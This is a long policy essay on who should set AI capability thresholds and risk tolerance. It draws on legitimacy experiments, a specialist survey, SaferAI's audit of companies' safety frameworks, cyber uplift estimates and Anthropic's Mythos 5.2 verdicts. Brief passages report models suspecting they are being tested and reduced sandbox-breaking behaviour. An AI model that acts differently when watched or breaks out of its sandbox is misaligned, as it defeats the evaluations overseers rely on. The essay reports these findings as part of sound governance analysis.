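In *Why it's not just about the outcome*, Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski describe an experiment with 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They asked each person to imagine that the local authorities were building a new underground line and needed a commission to plan it. Each person then chose between two possible commissions, three times. Five features of the commissions varied at random, including who sat on them, whether their negotiations were public and how far they overspent. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the features vary independently, so researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

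The size of the budget overrun had the largest effect on which commission people chose. They were almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose one that went 0–10% over budget than one that went 20–30% over. Openness and the type of members also mattered, but less. People preferred members elected directly by the region's citizens to independent experts or delegates from local authorities.

Strebel and colleagues tested the theory of "stealth democracy", which holds that most people care about procedures only when they suspect that something has gone wrong. If so, the membership of the commission should have mattered more when it overspent badly, but they found no sign of this. Membership did matter more when the commission could carry out its plans without the local authorities' approval. *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance*, their article on the experiment,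 reports no similar increase for openness. People therefore seem to care most about who sits on a body when nobody else has to approve what it does. A committee writing harmonised standards is somewhere in between, since the European Commission checks its work but claims only limited power to change it.

Respondents also knew how much each commission would overspend before they chose it, which citizens never know. Nobody choosing the members of a pipe committee knows how many pipes will burst in forty years, so in practice people may have to rely more on the procedure than respondents did in this experiment.

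### Designing, deciding and advising

The commission in that experiment both planned the line and coordinated its construction, so the results can't show which of these jobs people would give to experts. Bertsou, in *Bring in the Experts?*, separated the stages of policymaking. In 2017 a polling company surveyed 7,357 people in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Italy and Greece. It showed each person two possible ways of making policy on one of five issues. Each way specified who would design the policy, who would make the final decision and who would carry it out. The options at each stage included elected politicians, a committee of independent experts and European Union institutions, and the final decision could also be made by referendum.

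People were about 9 percentage points more likely to choose a process if experts, rather than the national government, designed the policy. The effect was about the same if experts, rather than a parliamentary committee, carried it out. Giving the final decision to experts instead of parliament made no clear difference, but giving it to voters in a referendum added about 5 points.

Bertsou expected people to prefer that elected representatives make the decision, but found this only in Poland, where representatives led experts by 8 points. An average near zero could mean either that respondents were indifferent or that half strongly wanted experts to decide and half strongly objected.

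The results of the two experiments seem to conflict, since Bertsou found a preference for experts while Strebel and colleagues found that people preferred elected members. One likely reason is that the elected members in Strebel and colleagues' experiment were chosen specifically for the commission, whereas Bertsou compared experts with a national parliament. People who distrust parliament may still like electing a body for one job. In Bertsou's data, the preference for experts was concentrated among people with low or medium trust in politics.

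The effect of involving experts also depended on the issue. On climate change, experts added 18 points at the design stage, compared with 5 on the economy, and people preferred experts to parliament for the final decision by 7.5 points. This may be because people give experts more power over subjects that look technical. If so, when capability thresholds are set, people might let biologists decide how many deaths to risk without noticing that they had done so.

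Many experts can only advise. Graham (2026), in *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?*, compared experts with other sources of advice in an experiment with 2,376 people and 42 policy issues. People rated a process as more legitimate if the decision-makers had consulted a citizens' assembly, such as the French climate convention, than if they had sought no outside advice. Expert advice and written consultations raised the ratings more. Opinion polling was the only kind of advice that lowered them. Describing an assembly as representative, deliberative or both made no noticeable difference.

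The advice improved ratings of the process only when parliament made the decision. Referendums were rated higher to begin with. Graham also found that advice improved ratings most among people who disliked the policy, but did not make them more willing to accept the policy.

### Losing under a fair procedure

Psychologists and political scientists have long argued that people will accept decisions they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. But Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, argue that acceptance depends mainly on whether people got the outcome they wanted, and that democratic governments can achieve little by adjusting procedures. Arnesen (2017), in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, reports two survey experiments in which people also found a decision much more acceptable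 when it went their way.

A government can't give everyone the outcome they want, so research needs to look at the people who lose. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether the state should replace most welfare benefits with a payment of €200 a week to every adult. Each person then read about an invented decision that went against their opinion, made either by parliament or by voters in a referendum. In some versions, a citizens' assembly had first made a recommendation. It had either agreed with the respondent and been overruled, or disagreed and had its advice followed.

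Respondents rated the fairness of the procedure and their willingness to accept the decision, both from 0 to 10. The regression results imply these averages:

| Who made the decision | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, with no assembly | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament, overruling an assembly | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament, following an assembly | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Voters, with no assembly | 6.3 | 6.8 |
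| Voters, overruling an assembly | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Voters, following an assembly | 6.9 | 7.1 |

A referendum had the largest effect, raising perceived fairness by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.2. An assembly whose advice prevailed raised fairness by about 1 point and acceptance by 0.6. An overruled assembly still made the procedure seem a little fairer but had no clear effect on acceptance. These gains came mainly from people with little trust in politicians.

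Procedures therefore seem to matter more than Esaiasson and colleagues suggest, though Germann and colleagues left out the winners and so can't say how much more the outcome matters than the procedure. Their design also makes it hard to interpret the benefit of following an assembly. Whenever the decision-makers followed it, respondents also knew that fellow citizens who had heard the evidence disagreed with them. Some respondents may have given parliament credit for listening, while others may have begun to doubt their own opinion.

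The results for overruled assemblies may also be too reassuring for a politician who, like Emmanuel Macron, has promised to respect an assembly's proposals. Nobody in the Irish experiment had made such a promise, and breaking one could well do more damage than never holding an assembly. In a later experiment with 1,308 people, Germann again found that an assembly could substantially increase perceived legitimacy, but that even minor biases in its membership mattered.

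### Being accepted and deserving acceptance

People in the Irish experiment accepted defeat most readily after a referendum, but that doesn't make a referendum a good way to decide whether Peter's bridge will stand. If voters wrongly decide that it will, the bridge will fall however fair everyone thought the vote was. Acceptance can also be misplaced on questions of values. A company might convene an assembly on a question it cared little about, follow the advice, and gain public trust, or legitimacy in Abiri's sense, for other decisions it had made alone.

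People may also reject something they ought to accept, as a defendant's family may reject the verdict of a fair trial. Estlund's test concerns what qualified points of view could accept, whereas surveys measure what people do accept, usually after a minute's reading, and count unreasonable respondents too.

Surveys still provide some evidence about which arrangements deserve acceptance. If many people reject an arrangement after hearing the case for it, they may have noticed a fault that its designers missed. Acceptance also has practical value, because a standard works badly if manufacturers evade it and residents ignore its warnings. But acceptance shouldn't be the only test of a government's procedures, because a government could increase it by hiding its failures.

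### Which experts a panel hears

An informed opinion would be a better guide than a quick survey answer, but it may depend on who provides the information. In March 2021, researchers in Finland tested this by holding an online citizens' panel on the government's Covid-19 restrictions. They sent cards to 6,000 randomly chosen residents, and 70 people took part for the whole weekend, split into two groups of 35. One group questioned a law professor and a sociologist on Saturday, then a senior doctor and an epidemiologist on Sunday. The other group heard the same experts in the opposite order.

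The researchers expected the two health experts to increase support for restrictions and the lawyer and sociologist to reduce it. They also expected the experts who spoke first to have more influence. Participants asked the health experts about vaccines and new variants, and put most of their questions about the side-effects of restrictions to the lawyer and sociologist.

Support for restrictions, measured on a scale from 0 to 50, rose in both groups. The rise on Saturday was 0.66 points larger in the group that heard the legal and social experts first. The researchers had predicted the opposite, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant. The group that began with the health experts became keener on binding rules instead of recommendations, but this shift disappeared after it heard the legal and social experts on Sunday. The epidemic was getting worse at the time, which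 probably explains some of the rise in both groups.

This suggests, encouragingly, that the order of the speakers needn't determine the result. The format may have helped, because the participants wrote their own questions in small groups and discussed the answers afterwards, without lectures or briefing papers. However, groups of 35 are too small to rule out modest effects, and 64% of the participants were highly educated, compared with 23% of Finns.

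Everyone had also heard both kinds of expert by the end, so the trial can't show what happens when an organiser leaves one kind out. That is a more serious worry than the order in which the experts speak. A panel on biological thresholds that heard only from virologists might never think to ask how many harmless requests a filter would block. The Finnish participants' questions are some evidence for this, since they depended on which experts were there to answer.

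### What AI specialists thought in 2024

The most detailed evidence on AI thresholds comes from specialists. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report a survey linked to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Of those who gave their sector, about a quarter worked in universities, and between a fifth and a quarter worked in each of government, companies and civil society. Nearly half lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Those who agreed to be named included staff of Microsoft, Google and IBM, and Sebastian Hallensleben, the former chair of Europe's AI standards committee.

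The respondents rated 98 statements from −2, for strong disagreement, to 2, for strong agreement. These were some of the average scores:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set them | 1.08 |
| Academic and research institutions should have input | 1.43 |
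| AI companies should have input | 1.12 |
| The people most affected should have input | 1.04 |
| The public should have input | 0.66 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| State actors should check | 0.89 |
| AI companies should assess their own systems | 0.79 |

The respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They also thought that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They supported self-assessment despite these concerns, but they didn't have to choose between assessors. Many probably wanted the company to test its own model and someone else to check the work.

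They agreed, with an average score of 0.81, that a company should disclose publicly when any threshold is exceeded. They agreed more strongly that it should tell its own board (1.20) or an independent public body (1.16) when a capability threshold is exceeded. This ordering is defensible for a biological capability, because the details could help an attacker, although the statement on public disclosure was only about disclosing the breach, which a company could do without publishing those details.

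Respondents agreed less about what should follow. Opinions varied most on whether to define any thresholds by training compute, and nearly as much on whether capability thresholds should determine when a developer pauses its work. The average response was exactly zero on whether to avoid a strict rule against deploying systems that exceed a risk threshold, given how unreliable risk estimates are.

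Private-sector respondents were much less keen than the others for companies to notify an independent public body when a capability threshold is crossed (an average of 0.50 against 1.33). They were also roughly neutral on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), as Koessler and colleagues recommend, while the others mostly agreed (0.70). Company staff may have practical reasons for doubting this procedure, since nobody can yet estimate the risks well, but it would also force their employers to state how much harm they are willing to accept. Only about 25 respondents worked in the private sector, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

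The respondents gave mild support to justifying a risk threshold by expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about inferring acceptable risk from the dangers people accept in daily life, such as driving. Schuett and colleagues included a statement that proposed asking experts how much risk they would accept, but none that proposed asking citizens directly. If Estlund is right, experts have no special claim to answer that question.

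Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation on the OECD's AI website, which drew 45 participants. Anyone could reply, but participants included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Lennart Heim, who had co-written a paper on compute thresholds. Three participants had also answered the expert survey. The replies contain useful arguments, but they are weak evidence of what people outside the field think.

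### Polls about independent standards

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites two opinion polls of people outside the field. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In a Wall Street Journal poll, 57% favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place.

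These figures are good evidence that most Americans want more restraint than they think they are getting. The specialists also wanted outside checks, so the two groups seem to agree on this point. The 86% figure is more informative because the question mentioned a drawback, though "slows down" could mean anything from a week to a decade. The 63% figure is harder to interpret because the question, as Austin describes it, combined AI development with data centres. Someone who only wanted to stop a data centre near their home could have said yes.

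Austin uses the polls to argue that a few executives and officials are overriding the public's wishes, and calls for governance that is representative, transparent and accountable. The 86% support for independent standards is evidence for part of this argument, but those respondents could want very different institutions. One may want a federal agency to write the standards, another a panel of virologists and a third a citizens' assembly. They may also interpret "independent" differently, because a body can be independent of AI companies, of the government or of both. Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a safety body that AI companies would fund. Some respondents might call it independent because no single company controls it, but others would not.

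Bertsou's results suggest that people's answers about who should decide would also depend on the task, and setting standards includes both designing tests for a dangerous capability and deciding how much danger to tolerate.

A pollster could study people's views on these jobs separately with a conjoint experiment that varied who wrote the tests, who paid for them and who chose the acceptable risk. The choice of risk would be the hardest to explain, because respondents would have to weigh false alarms against misses, and their answers could change with the framing of the question, an effect that concerns Ivanković.

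## Audits and tests of AI companies' capability thresholds

For now, AI companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, regardless of public opinion. SaferAI, a research group that studies how companies manage AI risk, examined how twelve companies explain that choice. All twelve had published a frontier safety framework, as they had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six others had made the same promise but had not published a framework.

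### SaferAI's audit

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which first appeared in December 2025, scores each company's framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether the company states the most harm it is willing to accept. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

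A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could improve considerably without inventing anything. But it would have scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% on governance. SaferAI suggests that companies can adopt risk committees and auditors from banking, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

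Some of the lowest scores were for risk tolerance. No company said what probability of severe harm it would accept, and none explained how it had set a tolerance. Almost all scored 0% on seeking outside guidance or public input. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning relevant research and information that companies share through industry forums, but neither involves consulting the people who would bear the risk.

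A company that hasn't stated a risk tolerance still has one in practice. When its managers decide that a filter is good enough to start selling a model, they accept whatever risk gets past the filter, and outsiders can't tell how large they thought that risk was. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, including accepting the remaining risk. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored left such decisions to the chief executive and one other officer. Estlund's question about what makes the expert boss applies to these executives too. They may well understand the models better than anyone, but they can accept a risk on other people's behalf only because they run the company.

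Outside reviewers had little power to object. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with external evaluators' findings. Anthropic committed to a third-party review roughly once a year, but the review would cover only whether the company had followed its own procedures. ANSI's appeal panels are similarly limited. They can send a decision back but can't rule on technical questions, such as whether a pipe is strong enough.

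The companies can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. xAI included specific capability thresholds in its February 2025 draft but removed them from the final version that August. In between, it released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration in its second framework, but wrote only "substantially accelerating" in its third. SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it explained why at length. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a retreat.

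SaferAI's audit covered only the companies' frameworks, so it would underrate a careful company that writes little and overrate a careless one that writes well. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, even if it is far too high. Other raters have ranked the companies differently. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

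SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it scored, that of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. Leaving G42 out would not change the median. A more serious worry is that the criteria come from a risk-management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the audit. A low score therefore partly means that a company doesn't manage risk the way SaferAI recommends. The finding about risk tolerance depends less on SaferAI's views, because anyone can check the twelve documents for a probability or an account of how the company chose one.

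### How much harm counts as severe

A few companies and laws give figures for the severity of the harm they aim to prevent, but not for how likely that harm may be.

| Source | People | Damage | Probability accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | No figure |
| xAI's framework (2025) | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | No figure |
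| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's threshold for the number of people harmed is at least 40 times California's, and its threshold for damage is at least 200 times as high. An attack that killed 500 people and did little other damage would count under California's law and xAI's framework but not under OpenAI's. Google DeepMind refers to "severe" harm without defining it.

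The comparison is rough because the figures have somewhat different purposes. California's determines which risks companies' frameworks must address, and it applies to a single incident. OpenAI's defines which harms its framework covers, and OpenAI may also take precautions against smaller harms under other policies. Even so, a reader who saw "severe" in two frameworks could easily assume the companies meant the same thing.

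SB 53 does little to make the companies' figures more alike. Each company writes its own framework and can face a fine of up to $1 million for breaking it, but as Anterola and colleagues point out, the law sets no minimum that every company must meet. A company can therefore reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

### Similar words, different thresholds

Anterola and colleagues collected the thresholds of the three leading companies to see whether one minimum could cover them all. In biology, the wording they found comes to roughly this:

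| Company and version | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Significantly helps groups such as expert-backed teams to do far more damage than past catastrophes such as Covid-19 |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without human help |
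| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |

The three lower thresholds all concern help for people who couldn't manage alone, so a minimum based on them seems possible. But each depends on a word like "significantly" or "meaningful", and nobody has said how much help that means. Two companies could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

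Anthropic found the wording of its own thresholds hard to apply. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published in April 2026, it said it was difficult to be confident whether a model passed even the lower threshold. It also accepted that many models already gave "significant help" under a literal reading of the upper one. It still judged that Opus 4.7 fell short of the upper threshold, because a literal reading didn't match the dangers the policy was meant to address. It said it would probably revise the text, and had done so by August.

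Anthropic decided what its threshold meant, whether its model had reached it, and how the next version should be worded. It may have been right that the existing wording was poor, and judges also depart from the literal meaning of a statute when it would produce an absurd result. But judges don't usually write the statutes they interpret, and they don't sell the products those statutes restrict.

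A threshold still makes a difference where one exists. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as highly capable under its framework and introduced safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks at the time, so it left precautions to the company's discretion.

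### One calculation, worked through

To put such thresholds on a common scale, Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm that a model adds. As in the earlier biological example, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They do this with and without AI and take the difference.

They begin with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, which they divide among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware attacks on large organisations, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each:

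50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion a year

Next they suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They assume that this adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60% of the extra attempts succeed:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The same calculation for all ten kinds of attack gives $67.9 billion a year. If society will accept at most $1 billion, a figure taken from SB 53, the company must cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what open access would give them (1/67.9 ≈ 0.0147). The method turns a limit on harm into a target for safeguards, which an auditor could in principle test.

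Anterola and colleagues insist, with good reason, that the figures only illustrate the method. They chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would come to $500 billion, and that total could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their estimates of how well each kind of restriction keeps criminals out have no source. The figures also leave out the help AI gives defenders.

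The 60% is especially uncertain. It comes from Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts on the simulated network, where the testers had already provided a way in. Anterola and colleagues also multiplied their estimates of the chance of getting through each stage of such an attack and got 8.4%. They admit they can't reconcile the two figures. With 8.4%, the extra harm from this kind of attack would be about $1.7 billion instead of $12 billion.

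The $67.9 billion is also hard to compare with California's $1 billion, because it is a year's total for the whole world, while California's figure is for one incident. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from phishing, common fraud and similar crimes, few of which would individually do close to $1 billion of damage. A legislature might reasonably accept more than $1 billion a year of additional petty crime in return for a useful technology, but much less damage than that from an attack on a power grid.

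The method is still an improvement on "meaningful uplift" because it shows people what they disagree about. A security engineer who distrusts the $12 billion figure can challenge the 60%, and a citizen who thinks $1 billion is too much to lose can challenge that figure without learning anything about ransomware. They are in the same position as the two residents who complained about the water pipe, except that each can see which number to dispute.

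Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on whether a model can complete the whole simulated attack with a fixed amount of computing, not on these sums. A model that can would need stronger safeguards. To avoid reacting to a fluke, they ask that the lower end of the statistical range for its success rate be above zero. But their method puts it above zero whenever the model has succeeded even once, so a single lucky run would be enough. That may be the right rule anyway, because one success shows that the model can complete the attack, just as one recovered key showed that SIKE was broken.

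### Why they set no biological threshold

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons but declined to give a number because there are almost no past attacks to learn from. Experts can estimate how likely a hypothetical attacker would be to get through each stage, and a well-run panel can make those estimates more careful, but there are too few real attacks to check them against.

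The structure of the calculation is also in doubt, because a nearly impossible stage keeps the overall chance low only if attackers cannot bypass it, and some stages can have more than one route. If a stage has two independent routes that each work 10% of the time, the chance of getting through is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. An analyst who considered only one route would underestimate that chance by nearly half. Anterola and colleagues regard the number of usable routes as an open question for specialists. They also expect laboratory automation and AI design tools to weaken barriers that now depend on practical skill.

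One proposal describes evidence that would let someone set a threshold later. Specialists would estimate how much a model helps attackers at the stages that now stop them, and a computer would combine these estimates thousands of times to show the range of possible results. Stronger safeguards would follow if the 90th-percentile result exceeded a limit fixed in advance, such as a doubling of the attacker's chance of success.

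Choosing the 90th percentile means acting when there is at least a 10% chance that the model has passed the limit. By the rule Ana and Ben used, this treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thought a miss was 99 times as bad would choose the 99th percentile. Anterola and colleagues also make a choice about which deaths their threshold is for by aiming it at attacks with mass casualties, and they acknowledge that California's law covers attacks that kill far fewer people.

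Their method draws on earlier work led by Malcolm Murray, who also co-wrote SaferAI's audit. Both papers recommend that companies express risk as a combination of probability and severity, but they aren't independent sources for that view.

### Written tests and work at the bench

Even with an agreed threshold, testers would have to determine whether a model had crossed it. Current models appear highly capable on written biology tests. Expert virologists score about 22% on one test of practical virology. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 scored about 35% in May 2025 and GPT-5 about 41% that August, and by spring 2026 the best models had reached about 52%. On some other sets of questions about biological threats, models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them.

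A model that can answer a virologist's questions may still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this more directly in a randomized trial, in which 153 novices worked on a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed the tasks.

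Models of that period already beat experts on the virology test, but it would have been badly wrong to infer from the scores that a novice with a chatbot could do a virologist's work. Besides knowing the answer, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and then carry out the advice by hand. The written test skips all of this because its questions describe problems that someone else has already noticed.

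An earlier experiment, which the American research organisation RAND published in 2024, had a similar result. Anterola and colleagues recount that teams planned imaginary biological attacks, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. Judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

Neither result shows that models give no help. A trial with 153 people can miss a modest improvement, which could still matter if many people tried. The results also date quickly because laboratory trials take months to run and report. By the time the novices' results appeared in February 2026, companies had released several more capable models. Written tests are quick enough to keep up with new models, but they measure the danger less directly. The upper thresholds are about what a model does for experts, so novices are the wrong people to study for them.

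The laboratory evidence so far gives a reason to doubt that high scores prove danger, but much less reason to believe that low scores prove safety, because a model that couldn't answer the questions might still improve in some way that nobody had thought to ask about. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, who argued that models could already guide people through laboratory work that specialists had thought depended on hands-on experience. If they are right, the trials may not be reassuring for long.

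### Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a more restricted version for the public. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's upper biological threshold. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model, that threshold concerns whether a well-resourced team could use the model to replace the extremely specialised experts it would need to design and deploy a novel weapon.

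Much of the evidence came from an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific problem with the model's help. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results from Anthropic's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. One scenario was about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another was about rare-earth elements. Both were presumably harmless substitutes for weapons work. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first and 14 of the 16 in the second said they couldn't have finished in the time without the model.

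Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The teams' 16 hours amount to about two working days, so the new model seems to have made them more than seven times as fast. But no report from this model or any earlier one scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at searching the literature and analysing data, but poor at judging whether an idea was new or which technical details mattered.

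The decision therefore depended on which results counted most. The estimate of how much time the model saves experts had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5, which matters most if the danger is that experts can work faster. But the best score of 3 out of 10 suggests that the model doesn't supply the judgement of a rare specialist. Anthropic's threshold is about replacing that specialist, so the company's conclusion fits the evidence reasonably well.

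Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion but not with the way Anthropic reached it. He complained that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes," in which the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have risen somewhat, and decides whether this feels like enough. He wanted to know what result would have led to the opposite verdict. He also doubted that the method would give advance warning of a model that overcame these weaknesses. Anthropic's earlier uplift trials at least had a cutoff, a doubling of participants' scores, which anyone could compare with the result.

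MCNAIR had raised a related worry about Mythos 5.1. That verdict depended mostly on human experts finding the model's ideas and advice inadequate, and some of the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. In a panel that small, replacing one expert could change the result. Condorcet's jury theorem offers little reassurance because it assumes independent judgments, and a few specialists from the same small field may share blind spots.

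Models may also recognise that they are being tested and so behave differently. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2's outputs included suspicions of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models.

Anthropic had said that Mythos 5 fell short of the upper threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than before and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It then revised the threshold and found, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the new one. Anthropic therefore judged the two models against different thresholds.

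*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both biological thresholds with Mythos 5, though it judged that the model met only the lower one. The post proposes extra warning levels between the two, based on how far a model removes the obstacles that hold attackers back. These levels would name decisions that companies already make between the thresholds, but someone would have to choose exactly where each level begins.

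With Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again restricted access without finding that the model had crossed the upper threshold. Fable refuses most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This is a sensible way to act on uncertain evidence, but it also means that the verdict on the threshold mattered less than who passes the verification.

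### A doubtful verdict on AI research

The same system card also assesses a numerical threshold, which applies when AI doubles Anthropic's pace of progress in AI. According to thezvi, the company estimated the pace at 1.88 times normal, with a range from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 re-estimates came out at 2 or more. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz thought the company couldn't rule out a doubling on those figures and should have treated the threshold as met.

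If 32 re-estimates in 100 mean a probability of about 32%, declaring the threshold not crossed makes sense only to someone who thinks a miss is at most about twice as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic may have had other evidence, and the re-estimates aren't quite probabilities. But because the threshold was precise, an outsider could say exactly where he disagreed, which he couldn't do for biology.

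The day after the release, Anthropic said in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold after all. Its measurements had not changed, but its policy covers progress that the company either observes or expects, and it now expected enough progress from future models to meet the threshold.

### What experts can decide alone

A legislature, or a body answerable to it, should set the risk tolerance. Experts can tell it what other industries accept and what a given limit would cost, but none of this evidence entitles them to make the choice. The companies have not explained how they chose their own tolerances, and the published definitions of severe harm range from just over 50 victims in California's law to thousands in OpenAI's framework. More testing wouldn't narrow that range, because the tests measure what models can do and can't determine how many deaths are too many.

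Experts have a better claim to set the capability threshold than the risk tolerance, but they shouldn't set either alone. Given a tolerance and good records, deriving the threshold would be mostly technical work, which may be possible in cybersecurity within a few years. In biology the records don't exist, so whoever writes the threshold has to make choices, such as using the 90th percentile or focusing on novices instead of expert teams. Experts should draft the threshold, but someone accountable to the public should approve those choices before the company tests its model against it.

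The capability finding is the strongest case for leaving a decision to experts, at least for the measurements. Citizens have nothing useful to add about whether a model completed an attack six times out of ten, or whether a bacteriophage report is feasible. Experts should also design the trials, provided they publish the choices that affected the result. They can give the verdict too when the evidence is lopsided, since Ana and Ben would then agree. At 32%, or when three graders are unsure, the verdict depends on how bad a miss would be relative to a false alarm, and the experts need to be given that ratio. The company's own staff shouldn't be the only experts involved, however good they are, because SaferAI found little to stop an employer from overruling them.

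According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 and has equally robust safeguards. Outside testers could check the claim about robustness by trying to get dangerous answers past the filter. They could also count the harmless requests the filter still refuses, but they have no special authority to decide how much research should be slowed to make the filter safer.

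## Proposed and existing bodies for certifying AI capability thresholds

Somebody has to appoint outside testers, decide what they may see, and settle their disagreements with the company. In the European Union, AI companies still do most of this themselves, though the European Commission can now step in. The United States has a voluntary review with unpublished rules, and in June 2026 its government sent a letter that forced two models out of use. Executives at two AI companies have proposed new regulators, and three of the largest companies are planning a body of their own.

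### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable general-purpose models, but it doesn't specify how. The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to fill in the details. Companies may sign the code or show another way that they comply with the Act. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code doesn't give companies that follow it a legal presumption of conformity.

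Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on three drafts. The process was much more open than that of JTC 21, the committee writing Europe's AI standards, because anyone could read the drafts and find out who was responsible for them. But the participants had no vote and the chairs didn't need consensus, so commenters had to persuade experts whom the European Commission had picked.

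The list of systemic risks changed between drafts. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of risks that companies should only consider. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Comments probably contributed to these changes, but it is hard to tell whose. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the big developers had separate workshops with the chairs.

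Under the code, each company divides a risk into tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and includes at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. The company explains how it will judge whether the risk is acceptable, then makes that judgement itself. It sends its framework and a report on each new model to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the public sees at most summaries of these documents. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable one or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

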